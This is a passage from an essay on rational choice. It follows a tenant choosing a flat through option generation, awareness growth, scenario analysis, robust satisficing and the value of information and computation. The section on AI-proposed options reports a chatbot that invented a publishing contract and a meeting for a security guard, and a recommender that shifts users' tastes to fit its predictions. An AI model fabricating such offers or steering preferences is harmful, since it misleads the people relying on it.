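Weitzman also left out new opportunities that turn up at random. Pandora knows how many boxes there are and where to find them. The tenant can use his rule to decide how many more flats to view, but it won't help her think of sharing a house, moving to a cheaper town or asking her present landlord to fix the damp. The person with the free afternoon also has to think of options before he can compare them, so anyone who wants to help him needs to know how ideas arise.

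### How options come to mind

Psychologists long neglected how people find options, because an experiment is easier to run when the researcher supplies them. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, point out that someone who has missed a train is not given a set of options and must work out how to spend the wait. They define an option as a mental representation of an action that the person is considering as a candidate for choice. The action need not be possible. A visitor to Amsterdam may consider seeing Rembrandt's *Night Watch* tomorrow without knowing that the museum will be closed, and this still counts as an option, though one with "zero feasibility".

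They also observe that options form a hierarchy. A person planning a holiday may first choose between camping, a cruise and a rented cottage, and only then decide where to rent the cottage. This saves effort, because someone who has decided on a cottage doesn't have to compare campsites. But an early choice between vague options can also exclude a good specific one. If the tenant starts by deciding to rent a flat, she will compare only flats, however many she views.

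The early experiments mostly concerned people who had to act fast in a familiar setting. *Take The First* (Johnson and Raab, 2003) proposed that such people do well to choose one of the first options that occur to them instead of generating as many as they can. Handball players watched scenes of attacking play and named the moves they would consider. The first moves they thought of tended to be better than the later ones. If better options generally come first, a longer list mainly adds worse ones, and the player may choose one of those.

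"Take the first" is a heuristic in the strict sense, since it ignores every option that would have come up later. It relies on practice to make good moves come to mind first. The person with the free afternoon lacks this advantage if his first ideas are dull, and he isn't in a hurry. The tenant has rented only a few flats, so there is little reason to trust her first idea as much as a handball player's.

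Kalis and colleagues give another reason for caution in generalising from such experiments, which is that researchers have counted very different things as options. In a study of police officers facing a possible threat, the statement "I think the suspect has a gun" counted as an option because it was relevant to the officer's goal. In a study of basketball, the options were throws that differed in speed, angle and spin. A finding that more options help or harm in one of these settings may not hold in another. Most of the settings were also tightly constrained, as in chess problems. This makes them convenient for experiments but unlike decisions such as where to live.

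Morris, Phillips and Cushman (2016), in *Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice*, propose a two-stage explanation of why some options come to mind and others don't. First, habit brings to mind a handful of actions that have generally turned out well in the past, whatever the present circumstances. The person then deliberately works out how well each would do in the current situation. In their simulations, this process struck a good balance between the effort of planning and the quality of the result.

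Suppose, for example, that the tenant could live in fifty kinds of place, and that properly assessing each one reduces the value she ends up with by 1. If she assesses all fifty, she finds one worth 90 and ends up with 90 − 50 = 40. If she assesses only the five that have suited her best before, she may find one worth just 75, but she ends up with 75 − 5 = 70.

Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value Representation*, tested the idea in nine experiments with 3,972 US residents. They found that people think of candidates based on *cached* values, stored impressions of how good something has generally been. Looking up a cached value takes no fresh calculation. But people can think of an action that was good in the past even when its past success has no bearing on the present case, and may never think of one that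 suits only the present case.

Suppose the tenant has always lived close to her office and liked it, but now works from home. Flats near the office still occur to her first, and a house in a village, which she once rejected because of the commute, doesn't occur to her at all. At the second stage she may reason perfectly about the flats and notice that their location no longer matters. But her reasoning can only remove options that came to mind out of habit, so the village house stays off the list. She needs something that changes what comes to mind, which more careful calculation wouldn't do.

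One such aid is a list of what she wants. In *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (2015), Johannes Siebert and Ralph Keeney found that people without help miss many alternatives, including good ones, and that prompting them with their objectives helps them produce more and better alternatives. The tenant might write down "quiet", "low rent" and "room for a desk", then ask what would achieve each one. "Low rent" could suggest the village, and "quiet" could suggest staying where she is and asking for better windows.

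This routine is explicit management. It needs no probabilities or utilities, and it ends when she reaches the bottom of the list. Unlike Weitzman's rule, it can find new kinds of box. Once she has found a new kind, such as village houses, she can go back to the calculation to decide how many to view. The two approaches work well together here because she can use prompts when she doesn't yet know what to look for, then calculate where she knows the odds.

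The routine doesn't help someone decide whether finding options is worth the trouble. The handball player and someone choosing a sandwich shouldn't write a list. A tenant about to sign a two-year lease can easily spare an evening to look for options, because one good idea could be worth far more than the evening's work. This judgment is cruder than Douven's ratio, but it doesn't change when she rescales her utilities.

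### When a machine proposes the options

People can also ask someone else for ideas, and increasingly they ask an AI system. A chatbot's suggestions don't come from the tenant's own history, so they could include the village house that her habits leave out. But Ji (2026) warns in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that such systems can make some futures seem realistic and hide others, while people feel that they are choosing freely.

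Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time and showed them to a chatbot. Over several months, its replies went from praise to an offer of a publishing deal with an advance of 100,000 yuan and a 30 percent royalty. They named a real place in his town where an agent would meet him to sign the contract. He prepared carefully for the meeting, but the chatbot had made up both the appointment and the contract. He later printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the chatbot company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

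Like the visit to the closed museum, this option had zero feasibility. A museum's opening hours are easy to look up, but the guard's only evidence about the contract came from the system that had proposed it. An expected-utility calculation would have helped him little, because he would have based his probability that the contract was genuine on the same conversation.

A system can narrow a person's choices without inventing anything. Ji describes how institutions use AI to turn need into a predicted cost, merit into a score and opportunity into a threshold for eligibility. Suppose a housing association shows each applicant a ranked list of "suitable" flats. An applicant could compare the listed flats carefully, choose the best, and never learn that a ground-floor flat with a garden fell just below the cut-off. Other writers have proposed that people should be able to find out what they would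 have to change to get a different decision from such a system. Ji objects that this usually starts too late, after somebody has decided which outcome the person is supposed to want.

That objection is most serious for decisions that change a person's life, because the person's goals may still be forming. A student deciding whether to study computer science can't just supply utilities and ask for the best option, since the course may change what they value. Ji, borrowing from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, distinguishes *opting*, in which a person faces a momentous choice as their own, from *drifting* into a future through inertia or procedure. Someone who follows a ranked recommendation may have drifted even if they appear to have opted.

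Ji wants designers to be honest about the limits of prediction, to fit guidance to people's differing circumstances and, when a recommended path fails, to acknowledge and make up for the alternatives people lost. Ji supports these proposals with philosophical argument and examples, but doesn't measure how often AI suggestions lengthen or shorten people's lists of options. Someone worried about either effect can write down their objectives and their own ideas before asking an AI for more. They can then see what the AI has added and whether it has left out anything they cared about.

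### Options one might fail to carry out

The guard's contract raises the question of what may go into the expected utility formula, which ranks whatever it is given. This question affects ordinary options too. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, notes that one can compute an expected utility for the proposition that somebody discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. It would be very high, but nobody can now choose to make that proposition true.

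An obvious answer, that a person's options are the things they are able to do, can imply that they should attempt something they doubt they can do. Hedden gives the example of Jane, a hiker who comes to a raging creek. She could in fact ford it, which would be the best outcome because it avoids a detour. But the water is fast and reaches halfway up her thighs, and she seriously doubts that she can get across. If "ford the creek" is one of her options, it ranks highest, so according to the theory, she should wade in.

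The problem arises because the expected utility of an act averages over what might happen *given that the agent performs the act*. Given that Jane fords the creek, the chance that she tries and fails is zero, so the risk of being swept away doesn't affect the expected utility of fording it.

Counting only the things Jane believes she can do as her options doesn't help, because she may be wrong, and a theory shouldn't tell her to do the impossible. Counting only the things she knows she can do doesn't help either. Hedden imagines a twin of Jane who has exactly the same beliefs and desires but faces a creek too strong for her to cross. If both are confident of getting across, only Jane knows that she can. The two would then have different options and might have to act differently, though neither could tell which of them she was.

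Hedden concludes that a person's options are the *decisions* they can make. Jane can decide to ford the creek, and she may then end up on the far bank or in the water. The calculation includes both outcomes and their probabilities.

The same correction can change the tenant's choice. "Live in flat A" has an expected utility of 60, against 55 for flat B. But suppose the landlord of flat A has other applicants, and the tenant puts her own chance of getting it at 0.7. Flat B will be gone by the time she hears back, and if she is refused she will have to sleep on a friend's sofa, which has a utility of 10. She can decide to apply for flat A but not to live there, and applying has an expected utility of 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45. Flat B is now the better choice, if she can be sure of getting it.

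Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, thinks Hedden is on the right track but doubts that treating options as decisions solves the whole problem. People can be unsure what they have decided, or whether they have the willpower to make a particular decision. Our ordinary descriptions of decisions are also too coarse. An expert marksman controls his aim so finely that he is in effect choosing among thousands of slightly different postures, and "He decides to shoot at the target" fits all of them. A description of the exact forces in his joints could pick out one posture, but it would mean nothing to him.

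Schwarz's solution is easiest to see in a robot. Its decision module can send a motor command that usually moves it to the left, but a slippery floor or a glass wall may stop the robot. Schwarz suggests giving each command a label, such as X, that carries no information about the world. The robot then assigns probabilities to what happens after each command, for instance 0.8 to moving left after X and 0.2 to staying put. When it learns that the floor is wet, it changes the probabilities and keeps the label. Designers of artificial agents already do roughly this, and Schwarz proposes to model human choice in the same way.

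This also helps with the person who could win £100 by naming the prime factors of 82,717. In a similar case from Schwarz, someone has to choose between two berries that look alike to them, one a blueberry and the other poisonous. They can eat the blueberry, but they can't choose to, because they can only choose the left berry or the right one. Someone who can't factor the number is in the same position. They can choose to say "181 and 457", but until they have worked out the factors, they have no more reason to say that than any other pair of numbers.

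Schwarz accepts ordinary descriptions in decision tables, such as "eat a berry from this bush", instead of meaningless labels. They usually do no harm, because the details they leave out rarely affect the result. Where failure is a real possibility, he recommends listing the decision or the attempt instead of the completed act. Before she calculates anything, the tenant can check whether she can make each option on her list happen just by deciding to. Where she can't, she replaces it with the step she can take, such as "apply for flat A".

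## Choosing the states and beliefs to reason with

Once the tenant has listed her options, she needs to list what might happen and give each possibility a probability. Her table has only two states, tram and no tram, and each covers many different futures. For example, the trams may be quiet or may squeal round a bend under her bedroom window. Suppose she gave flat A a utility of 80 with the tram because a quiet line would be worth 100 and a noisy one 60, and she thinks these equally likely. Splitting the tram state in two would then leave the expected utility of flat A at 60. But perhaps she was thinking only of a quiet line when she wrote 80, and a noisy one would be worth 40. The utility of flat A with the tram should then be 60, which makes its expected utility 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 30 = 48, and she should take flat B.

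She can rely on the rough table only if a finer one would lead to the same choice. She can't tell whether it would by studying the rough table, because the rough table contains the same 80 whether or not a finer one would change her choice.

Savage worried about this too. He compared small worlds with a "grand world" that leaves nothing out. In his example of a lottery, the ticket holder may win a car or a goat, face a firing squad, or stay as he was. The car is an outcome within the lottery, but its value depends on what happens to its owner afterwards.

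### Probabilities that work only inside the table

A small world can be consistent and still give the wrong probabilities. Savage called a small world a *pseudo-microcosm* if it satisfies all his axioms of consistent choice, and a *microcosm* only if its probabilities and utilities also agree with those of the grand world.

The difference matters because Savage's theory derives a person's probabilities from her choices between bets. Suppose a friend offers the tenant a bicycle as a prize. It would add 2 to her utility if the tram line opens, and 6 if it doesn't, because she would then ride it every day. She thinks the probability of the tram is 0.6, so winning the bicycle if the line opens is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to her, and winning it if the line doesn't open is worth 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. A bicycle for certain is worth the sum, 3.6. She would therefore be equally happy with the bet on the tram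 and a one-in-three lottery ticket for the bicycle. If her friend assumes that the bicycle is worth the same to her either way, he will conclude that she gives the tram a probability of 1/3. Savage's formula for the small-world probability *Q* of an event *B* shows where the error comes from:

$$Q(B) = P(B)\times\frac{\text{average gain from the prize if } B \text{ happens}}{\text{average gain from the prize overall}} = 0.6\times\frac{2}{3.6} = \frac{1}{3}$$

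The error is harmless as long as only bicycles are at stake. Savage showed that the utilities of a pseudo-microcosm are always correct and that calculating with *Q* ranks the bets correctly. But if someone used the 1/3 to choose a flat, flat A would come out at 46.7, below flat B, although it is worth 60 by the tenant's real beliefs.

To prevent this, the difference in value between the prizes must be the same, on average, whichever state occurs. So the friend should have offered £50, which is worth about the same to the tenant with or without a tram. Savage could find no way to check this condition without taking the grand world "much too seriously". He felt that people were unlikely to be fooled in practice, but called the lack of a usable test "ground for caution". He was more confident about lotteries, because the number drawn affects most people's lives only through the lottery itself.

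### Does the theory apply outside small worlds?

Binmore argues in *Making decisions in large worlds* that Bayesian decision theory is valid only in small worlds, and that we need to look beyond it for a general account of rational choice.

The argument for this limit starts from why consistency is useful. Savage's axioms require a person's choices to be consistent, but they don't require her beliefs to be accurate. In a small world, she can consider every piece of news she might receive, ask what she would believe after each one, and revise her present beliefs until all these answers agree. She can't do this in a large world, because some news will be of a kind she has never imagined. When such news arrives, she may sensibly change her mind in a way her old probabilities don't allow. Savage tried to develop different ideas for large worlds in the second half of his book, but Binmore reports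 that those who know of this attempt usually call it a failure. Restricting the theory to small worlds therefore leaves no agreed theory for large ones.

Defenders of the theory can reply that every analysis simplifies. Hammond (2025), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, quotes the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. Hammond thinks satisficing makes more sense for choosing a model than for choosing an option within it. On this view, the tenant should settle for a good enough table and then choose the option in it that maximizes expected utility.

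This reply shows that a simplified table can be good enough, but it doesn't show that the tenant's table is. An engineer who ignores air resistance usually knows how large the error will be, but the tenant has no such estimate. A calculation may also leave out more than a rule of thumb does. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, point out that formal analysis is so demanding that it usually covers only a few propositions, while a heuristic can take rough account of many loosely defined considerations. For example, the rule "Rent in a building where people stay for years" takes some account of noise, damp, neighbours and landlords without listing any of them.

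Binmore's limit is therefore a good reason not to treat the answer from a small table as the only rational one, but the tenant can still use the table if they are ready to change it. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) discusses models of learning that handle large worlds similarly, by keeping the procedure open to new concepts.

### When a new possibility turns up

*Awareness growth* means coming to consider a possibility one had not thought of before. Suppose the tenant reads the lease for flat A and realises that the owner may sell the building, which would force her to move out within weeks. She gives this outcome a probability of 0.2 and a utility of 5.

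Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, can't tell her what to do with the other two numbers. It moves probability around among states that are already on the list, and a sale wasn't on it. One natural approach is to keep the old states in their old ratio of 3:2 and share the remaining 0.8 between them:

| | Tram, no sale (0.48) | No tram, no sale (0.32) | Owner sells (0.2) | Expected utility |
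|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 80 | 30 | 5 | 49 |
| Flat B | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

Flat A falls from 60 to 49, so flat B is now the better choice. Any probability of a sale above 1/11, or about 9 percent, reverses the original decision.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) call this approach *reverse Bayesianism* and derive it from conditions on how a person's preferences change as her awareness grows. For any two old states *s* and *t*, the new probabilities must satisfy:

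$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(s)}{P_{\text{new}}(t)} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(s)}{P_{\text{old}}(t)}$$

The name comes from running Bayes' rule backwards, which lets the tenant recover her old beliefs. If she learns that the owner won't sell, the probability of the tram becomes 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 again. The rule doesn't set the probability of a sale, so she has to judge that separately.

The philosopher Anna Mahtani found a problem with the rule. Suppose a guest in a flat that Bob rents and shares with his landlord hears someone singing in the shower, and thinks it is either Bob or the landlord. Bob is the only tenant the guest knows of, so "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" have the same probability. The guest then realizes there may be a second tenant. Unless the second tenant has no chance of being the singer, the guest can't keep the probabilities of both statements in their old ratio to the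 probability that the landlord is singing.

In an example from Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, someone sees their partner enter their best friend's house after she said she had to work late. They suspect an affair, but also consider an innocent friendship. Another friend then suggests that the partner and best friend may be planning a surprise birthday party. This new possibility should change the ratio between the probabilities of the two earlier explanations, making an affair seem less likely relative to an innocent friendship.

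The same thing can happen to the tenant. Suppose the owner would sell only if the city dropped the tram. The tenant has learned nothing about the city's plans, so the overall probability of the tram should stay at 0.6, and the whole 0.2 for a sale should come from the 0.4 for "no tram". If the owner would instead sell only if the line opened, because a developer would then make a good offer, the 0.2 should come from the 0.6 for "tram".

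| When the owner might sell | Tram, no sale | No tram, no sale | Owner sells | Expected utility of flat A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regardless of the tram | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.2 | 49 |
| Only if the city drops the tram | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 55 |
| Only if the line opens | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 45 |

If the owner would sell only without a tram, flat A is worth the same as flat B instead of 6 less. If the probability of a sale were 0.1, the choice of ratio would determine which flat is better. Flat A would be worth 54.5 under reverse Bayesianism and 57.5 if the owner would sell only without a tram.

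A defender could restrict reverse Bayesianism to new possibilities that have no bearing on the old ratio. This seems right, and it makes the rule a sensible default. But before applying the rule, the tenant has to judge without its help whether a sale has anything to do with the tram.

### A state for everything else

The tenant could try to prepare for surprises by including the state "something I haven't thought of" from the start. This *catch-all* state builds unawareness into the calculation as one more uncertainty. Suppose she gives it a probability of 0.1 and scales the other states down. If the flats have utilities *x*<sub>A</sub> and *x*<sub>B</sub> in the catch-all state, their expected utilities are:

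$$EU(A) = 0.9\times 60 + 0.1\,x_A = 54 + 0.1\,x_A$$

$$EU(B) = 0.9\times 55 + 0.1\,x_B = 49.5 + 0.1\,x_B$$

Flat A stays ahead unless flat B's utility is more than 45 higher in the catch-all state. She needs only the gap between the two utilities, but even that depends on what the surprise is. If the owner of flat A sells, the gap is 50, and she should choose B. If the city puts a new tax on all tenants, the gap is about zero. She can't average over the surprises without listing them, just as Douven's man with the free afternoon couldn't evaluate "do something else". If she assumes that surprises will lower both utilities equally, including the catch-all state doesn't affect the comparison.

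Experience can help. A builder whose jobs usually overrun by a fifth can add a fifth to the next estimate without knowing what will go wrong. If people have lived in flat B's building for thirty years while flat A's is new, most of B's problems have probably come to light already. The tenant then has some reason to set the gap in B's favour, but little reason to set it at 45 rather than 20.

It is also unclear how the catch-all's probability should change when she thinks of a new possibility. If the sale's probability comes from the catch-all, the catch-all should become less probable. But discovering that she overlooked something this important could reasonably make her expect more surprises.

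Hammond objects to starting from a universal list of everything a person might consider, because nobody could write one. He prefers to cut the decision tree off where the analysis has to stop. At each cut, the decision maker gives a numerical estimate of the value that a complete analysis would have assigned to the missing part. She then works backwards from these estimates as usual, and Hammond argues that a form of expected-utility reasoning still holds for the shortened tree. She revises the tree when it grows, as Odysseus's did when the sorceress Circe told him about the Sirens.

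Chess programs use numbers of this kind to evaluate positions they can't analyse to the end, and their designers can check the numbers against the results of a huge number of games. The tenant's 80 for flat A with a tram is a similar estimate, since it stands for years of living there, but she has only a few earlier flats to check it against. Hammond warns that someone who ignores the possibility of growth will end up "lurching from one model to the next". Even strong players can fail to revise a model in time, which is how he explains a famous chess move described at the time as "the blunder of the century".

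### What a table can safely leave out

Even if the tenant can't put every surprise into the table, she can ask which omissions are harmless. Grant and Quiggin give two conditions under which the best choice in a small world is also part of the best overall plan in the large one.

One condition concerns utility. Let *v* be the utility of everything the person considers and *w* the utility of everything she doesn't. Her choices may affect both, but the considered events and choices must affect only *v*, and the others only *w*. Total utility must then have the form

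$$u = v + w + k\,v\,w$$

for some constant *k*, with 1 + *kv* and 1 + *kw* both always positive. The other condition is that the events she considers are statistically independent of those she doesn't. If *k* is zero, the two parts simply add up, and she doesn't need independence.

Suppose, for example, that the tenant's utility for a gain of *c* thousand pounds is 1 − 2<sup>−*c*</sup>. She then has constant absolute risk aversion, which means that extra money from elsewhere doesn't change her attitude to a gamble. The owner of her new flat offers her a choice between £1,000 for certain and £3,000 if the nearby tram works run late, which has an even chance. She hasn't thought about a £2,000 bonus that she has an even chance of getting from her employer.

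| | £1,000 for certain | £3,000 if the works run late |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Bonus unrelated to the works | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Bonus only if the works finish on time | 0.69 | 0.81 |

An unrelated bonus improves both offers, but the certain £1,000 is still the better choice, so ignoring the bonus does no harm. But if her employer is building the line and pays the bonus only when the works finish on time, the gamble becomes the better choice. It then guarantees her either £2,000 or £3,000, because she receives one payment whenever she misses the other.

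Grant and Quiggin also show that if both conditions hold at every stage as awareness grows, a person will still endorse her earlier decisions after taking into account the possibilities she has since discovered, but not any news about which of them came true. The sale of flat A's building doesn't meet both conditions because it affects the tenant only if she has chosen flat A, so it isn't separate from the choice she was considering.

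The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and nobody can check them for possibilities that haven't occurred to them. They are more useful to an adviser who knows more than the client, or to a tenant deciding which of the possibilities she has thought of belong in the table. She can leave out any possibility that would affect both flats equally and isn't linked to the tram. This works best for narrow decisions, such as an insurance excess or a small investment. If a surprise affects only the option she chose, or tends to occur with a state she had listed, her table was too small.

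### Comparing several small worlds

Sometimes people can identify the important uncertainty but can't agree on a probability for it, or have so little evidence that almost any number seems defensible. Decision analysts call this *deep uncertainty*. The best plan for a country's electricity supply may depend on whether cheap large-scale storage arrives within twenty years, and experts may disagree so much about the probability that an expected-utility calculation could support almost any plan.

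*Scenario-focused analysis* deals with this by using several small worlds. The analyst identifies the deep uncertainties and fixes each at a value worth examining, such as "cheap storage by 2035". Each combination of values is a scenario. Within a scenario, the analyst assigns ordinary probabilities to the remaining uncertainties and calculates the expected utility of every option. The people responsible then compare the results across scenarios and decide by discussion, without assigning probabilities to the scenarios.

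For the tenant, the deep uncertainty might be her job. Her employer is reorganising, and she has no idea whether the office will stay in the centre, close so that everyone works from home, or move to the suburb where flat A is. She adds two more options, a flexible short let and a studio:

| | Office stays | Office closes | Office moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 60 | 42 | 74 |
| Flat B | 55 | 58 | 36 |
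| Short let | 51 | 52 | 53 |
| Studio | 45 | 40 | 35 |

The studio comes last in every scenario, so she can drop it without knowing her employer's plans. The rest of the table shows that the office matters more than the tram, but it doesn't settle the choice. She might ask her manager before she signs anything, or look for a lease she can end early.

This method suits decisions that involve several people and a few large disagreements. One danger is that someone will average across the columns. Flat A has the highest average, but that matters only if the three scenarios are about equally likely, and the tenant doesn't know whether they are. The utilities must also be on a common scale, so that 55 means the same in every column. This can be difficult when a scenario is so unlikely that nobody can imagine what they would want in it. Unlike Savage's states, the scenarios don't have to cover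 everything that could happen, so if events resemble none of them, the analysts need to start again with new ones.

### Good enough under many beliefs

The tenant may still want a rule for choosing among the remaining options. Under *robust satisficing*, she sets a minimum acceptable utility and chooses the option that meets it across the widest range of states or beliefs. If her minimum is 50, the short let meets it in all three scenarios, while flats A and B each fall short in one. She therefore takes the short let, even though flat A or B would be better in some scenarios.

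The rule can also measure how wrong a probability could be before an option stops being good enough. Take her original choice between the two flats, with an estimate of 0.6 for the tram. If the true probability is *p*, flat A is worth 30 + 50*p*. The robustness of an option *a* is the largest error *h* at which it still reaches the minimum *m*:

$$R(a) = \max\{h : EU_p(a)\ge m \text{ for every } p \text{ within } h \text{ of } 0.6\}$$

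With a minimum of 50, flat A is good enough if *p* is at least 0.4, so her estimate can be too high by up to 0.2. Flat B is worth 55 whatever the probability, so it meets the minimum however wrong her estimate is. She should therefore choose flat B, even though flat A has the higher expected utility by her best estimate. With a minimum of 58, flat B is never good enough. Flat A meets the minimum if *p* is at least 0.56, so it becomes the better choice, though her estimate can be too high by only 0.04.

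Robust satisficing makes most sense when falling below some level would be a disaster and doing better than that level adds only a little. A tenant who can't afford to move again within the year is in this position. A tenant with savings and friends to stay with may give up a lot if she uses robust satisficing, for protection she doesn't need.

The rule also has hidden assumptions. Counting the scenarios in which an option passes treats them all as equally important, and splitting one scenario into two can change the count. Measuring errors from an estimate of 0.6 offers little protection if that number was a wild guess and the real probability is 0.1. The tenant should try a few different minimums. If the answer changes with the minimum, she needs a good reason for the one she chooses.

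### Getting beliefs from an AI system

All these methods work better if the tenant starts with better information. She could ask an AI system what might go wrong with flat A, and it might alert her to a possible sale before she noticed the clause in the lease. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) examines how far such help can go. An AI system can find existing information about options, outcomes, probabilities and utilities, or generate new information by predicting from data. For instance, someone wondering whether to try shellfish for the first time could learn from it that an allergic reaction is possible and that roughly 3 percent of people have the allergy.

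Villiger's answer depends on the kind of choice. In an *easy* choice, the person can in principle rank all the options, even if this takes some work. AI makes the process faster and the beliefs more accurate, just as checking a weather forecast leads to better decisions about umbrellas than glancing at the sky. AI also reduces unawareness by suggesting outcomes the person hadn't considered. The tenant would still have to decide how likely a sale is and whether it has anything to do with the tram, though she could ask the AI about those too.

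Villiger assumes that the AI draws correct conclusions whenever the relevant data exist and that its users can roughly judge how accurate it is. Much depends on the second assumption, which failed for the security guard with the publishing contract. The tenant can protect herself by checking the AI's suggestions, for instance by asking the owner whether a sale is planned.

Another problem with predicting what a person will like is that a system can become more accurate by changing her tastes. Villiger describes a film service that keeps recommending a type of film a viewer only half enjoys. People tend to like things more as they see more of them, so the viewer's tastes may change to match the prediction.

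The philosopher Ruth Chang calls a choice *hard* when neither option is better but they aren't equally good either, because they are valuable in such different ways. Villiger's example is someone choosing between becoming a doctor and becoming a philosopher. More accurate beliefs won't settle this choice. In Chang's view, the person can commit to one option and so create a new reason for it, such as wanting to be someone who takes responsibility for others. A conversation with an AI system may help her find such a reason, but it becomes her own only if she recognises and adopts it. A system that learns from behaviour may not detect that the choice was hard, since someone who has committed to tennis over football acts just like someone who always preferred tennis.

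A *transformative* choice leads to an experience whose value a person can't know until she has had it, and which may also change what she values. Becoming a parent is the standard example. An AI system that predicts the value from the reports of people who have already made the choice would have to convert their utilities to her scale. Suppose a friend who moved to a village rates it at 80. To convert this to her own scale, the tenant needs two outcomes that she knows are equally good for both of them. If sleeping on a sofa is 10 for her and 40 for her friend, and flat B is 55 for her and 70 for her friend, then each point on the friend's scale is worth 1.5 of hers, and the village is worth 10 + 1.5 × (80 − 40) = 70 to her. According to Villiger, such outcomes don't seem to exist. Ratings in words avoid the conversion, but people may mean different things by "rather liked".

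A system could also use the person's own messages, posts and viewing habits. Villiger argues that predictions from this data wouldn't be about parenthood, which she has never experienced, and that predictions about parenthood would have to come from people similar to her. He concludes that AI can't make a transformative choice rational.

This seems too strict as an argument against using such predictions at all. If similar people's experiences were a reliable guide, it would be odd to ignore them because they belonged to someone else. AI can also improve beliefs about the less personal consequences of having a child, such as the effects on income and sleep. Villiger has a better argument for the case where the predictions are accurate. Suppose a system could predict exactly how much someone would enjoy being a parent and how her values would change. She would still have to decide how to weigh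 what she wants now against what she would want afterwards, and data about the outcome can't settle that.

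## Deciding how long to think

The tenant now has two flats to compare, a list of what might happen and a probability for the tram. She could choose today, or wait and try to learn more, for instance by ringing the transport authority. The case for including this decision in the expected utility calculation is stronger than it was for finding options or preparing for surprises, because she can work out what an answer would be worth before she has it.

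### What an answer is worth

The University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, a course on engineering decisions, compares an expert who is always right to a clairvoyant. Suppose the tenant could consult one about the tram. If the clairvoyant says the line will open, she takes flat A and gets 80. Otherwise she takes flat B and gets 55. Before she asks, she can expect

$$0.6\times 80 + 0.4\times 55 = 70$$

Without the clairvoyant she takes flat A, which is worth 60, so certainty about the tram is worth 10 to her. This is the *value of perfect information*. It equals the chance that flat A is the wrong choice times what she would lose in that case, or 0.4 × 25. Ronald Howard, whose 1966 work founded the theory of information value, asked how much a person should pay for a piece of information. No report on the tram can be worth more to her than certainty, so 10 is the upper limit.

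Suppose the official at the transport authority is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the line will open. In 100 cases like hers, the line opens in 60, and he predicts this in 48 of them. It stays closed in 40, and he wrongly predicts a tram in 8 of them. He says "no tram" in the other 44 cases, but the line still opens in 12 of those. Flat A is worth only about 44 when he says "no tram", so she switches to B. Her average over all 100 cases is 65, which makes the call worth 5. If the time and trouble of calling matter less to her than that, she should ring.

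For a forecast that is right with probability *r*, where *r* is at least 0.6, the same sum gives a value of

$$25\,(r - 0.6)$$

A forecast that is right 60 percent of the time therefore has no value to her. If it predicts no tram, the probability of the tram falls to 0.5 and the expected utility of flat A falls to 55, the same as flat B's, so she still has no reason to change her choice.

Information can be worthless, but under the standard theory free information can't do harm on average. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson. For possible results *e*,

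$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a EU(a\mid e)\;\ge\;\max_a EU(a)$$

The right-hand side is what the tenant gets by choosing now. If she looks first, she can still take flat A whatever she learns, which gives her the same 60 on average, and she may sometimes do better by switching. The proof assumes that looking takes no money, time or effort, that it doesn't affect whether the tram comes, and that she has definite probabilities. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele show that the result doesn't hold for people with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible existing theories of how such people should choose. So a tenant who can say only that the probability is between 0.3 and 0.7 has no guarantee that looking first is at least as good as choosing now.

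### From information to thinking

Now suppose nobody at the authority picks up the phone, but the tenant has the city's accounts and planning documents on her laptop. She has the facts but hasn't worked out what they imply for the tram.

Going through the documents can help her only because, unlike an ideal maximizer of expected utility, she doesn't already know everything that follows from her information. We can therefore treat the result of a computation as something she is uncertain about, like tomorrow's weather. She can then estimate the value of spending an evening on the accounts in the same way she estimated the value of the phone call.

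According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014), James Matheson pointed this out in 1968, and Good independently proposed using the idea to control a chess program's search. Good later used the name "Type II rationality" for agents that optimally decide how much to think before they act. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald then developed the theory for artificial intelligence. The *value of computation* is how much a piece of thinking is expected to improve the final decision, minus the utility lost by doing that thinking. Their definition includes any further thinking that the first piece makes worthwhile. *Metareasoning* is reasoning about which reasoning to do and when to stop.

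Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman made early practical use of the expected value of computation. Their paper *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* describes part of a system called Protos, which used it to decide how much effort to spend on a problem before acting. They applied the techniques in a high-stakes medical domain.

Hay and colleagues model the problem as a *metalevel decision process*, a decision problem in which the moves are steps in thinking. Suppose the tenant can check one set of accounts at a time. Each check gives an answer about the tram that is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, and lowers her utility by 0.5.

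| Part of the process | Meaning | For the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Belief state | What the results so far imply | Her current probability for the tram |
| Computation | A step that may change the belief state | Checking one set of accounts |
| Cost | What each step uses up | 0.5 per check |
| Stopping | Ending the thinking and taking the best option | Signing for flat A or flat B |

A plan for thinking is then worth the average value of the option it leads to, minus the average cost of the thinking:

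$$E\big[\max_i \mu_i - cN\big]$$

Here *μ<sub>i</sub>* is the expected utility of option *i* when the thinking stops, *N* is the number of computations and *c* is the cost of each. Hay and colleagues prove that the best plan uses, on average, at most as many computations as the value of perfect information divided by *c*. For the tenant, this limit is 10/0.5 = 20 computations.

### Why one step ahead is not far enough

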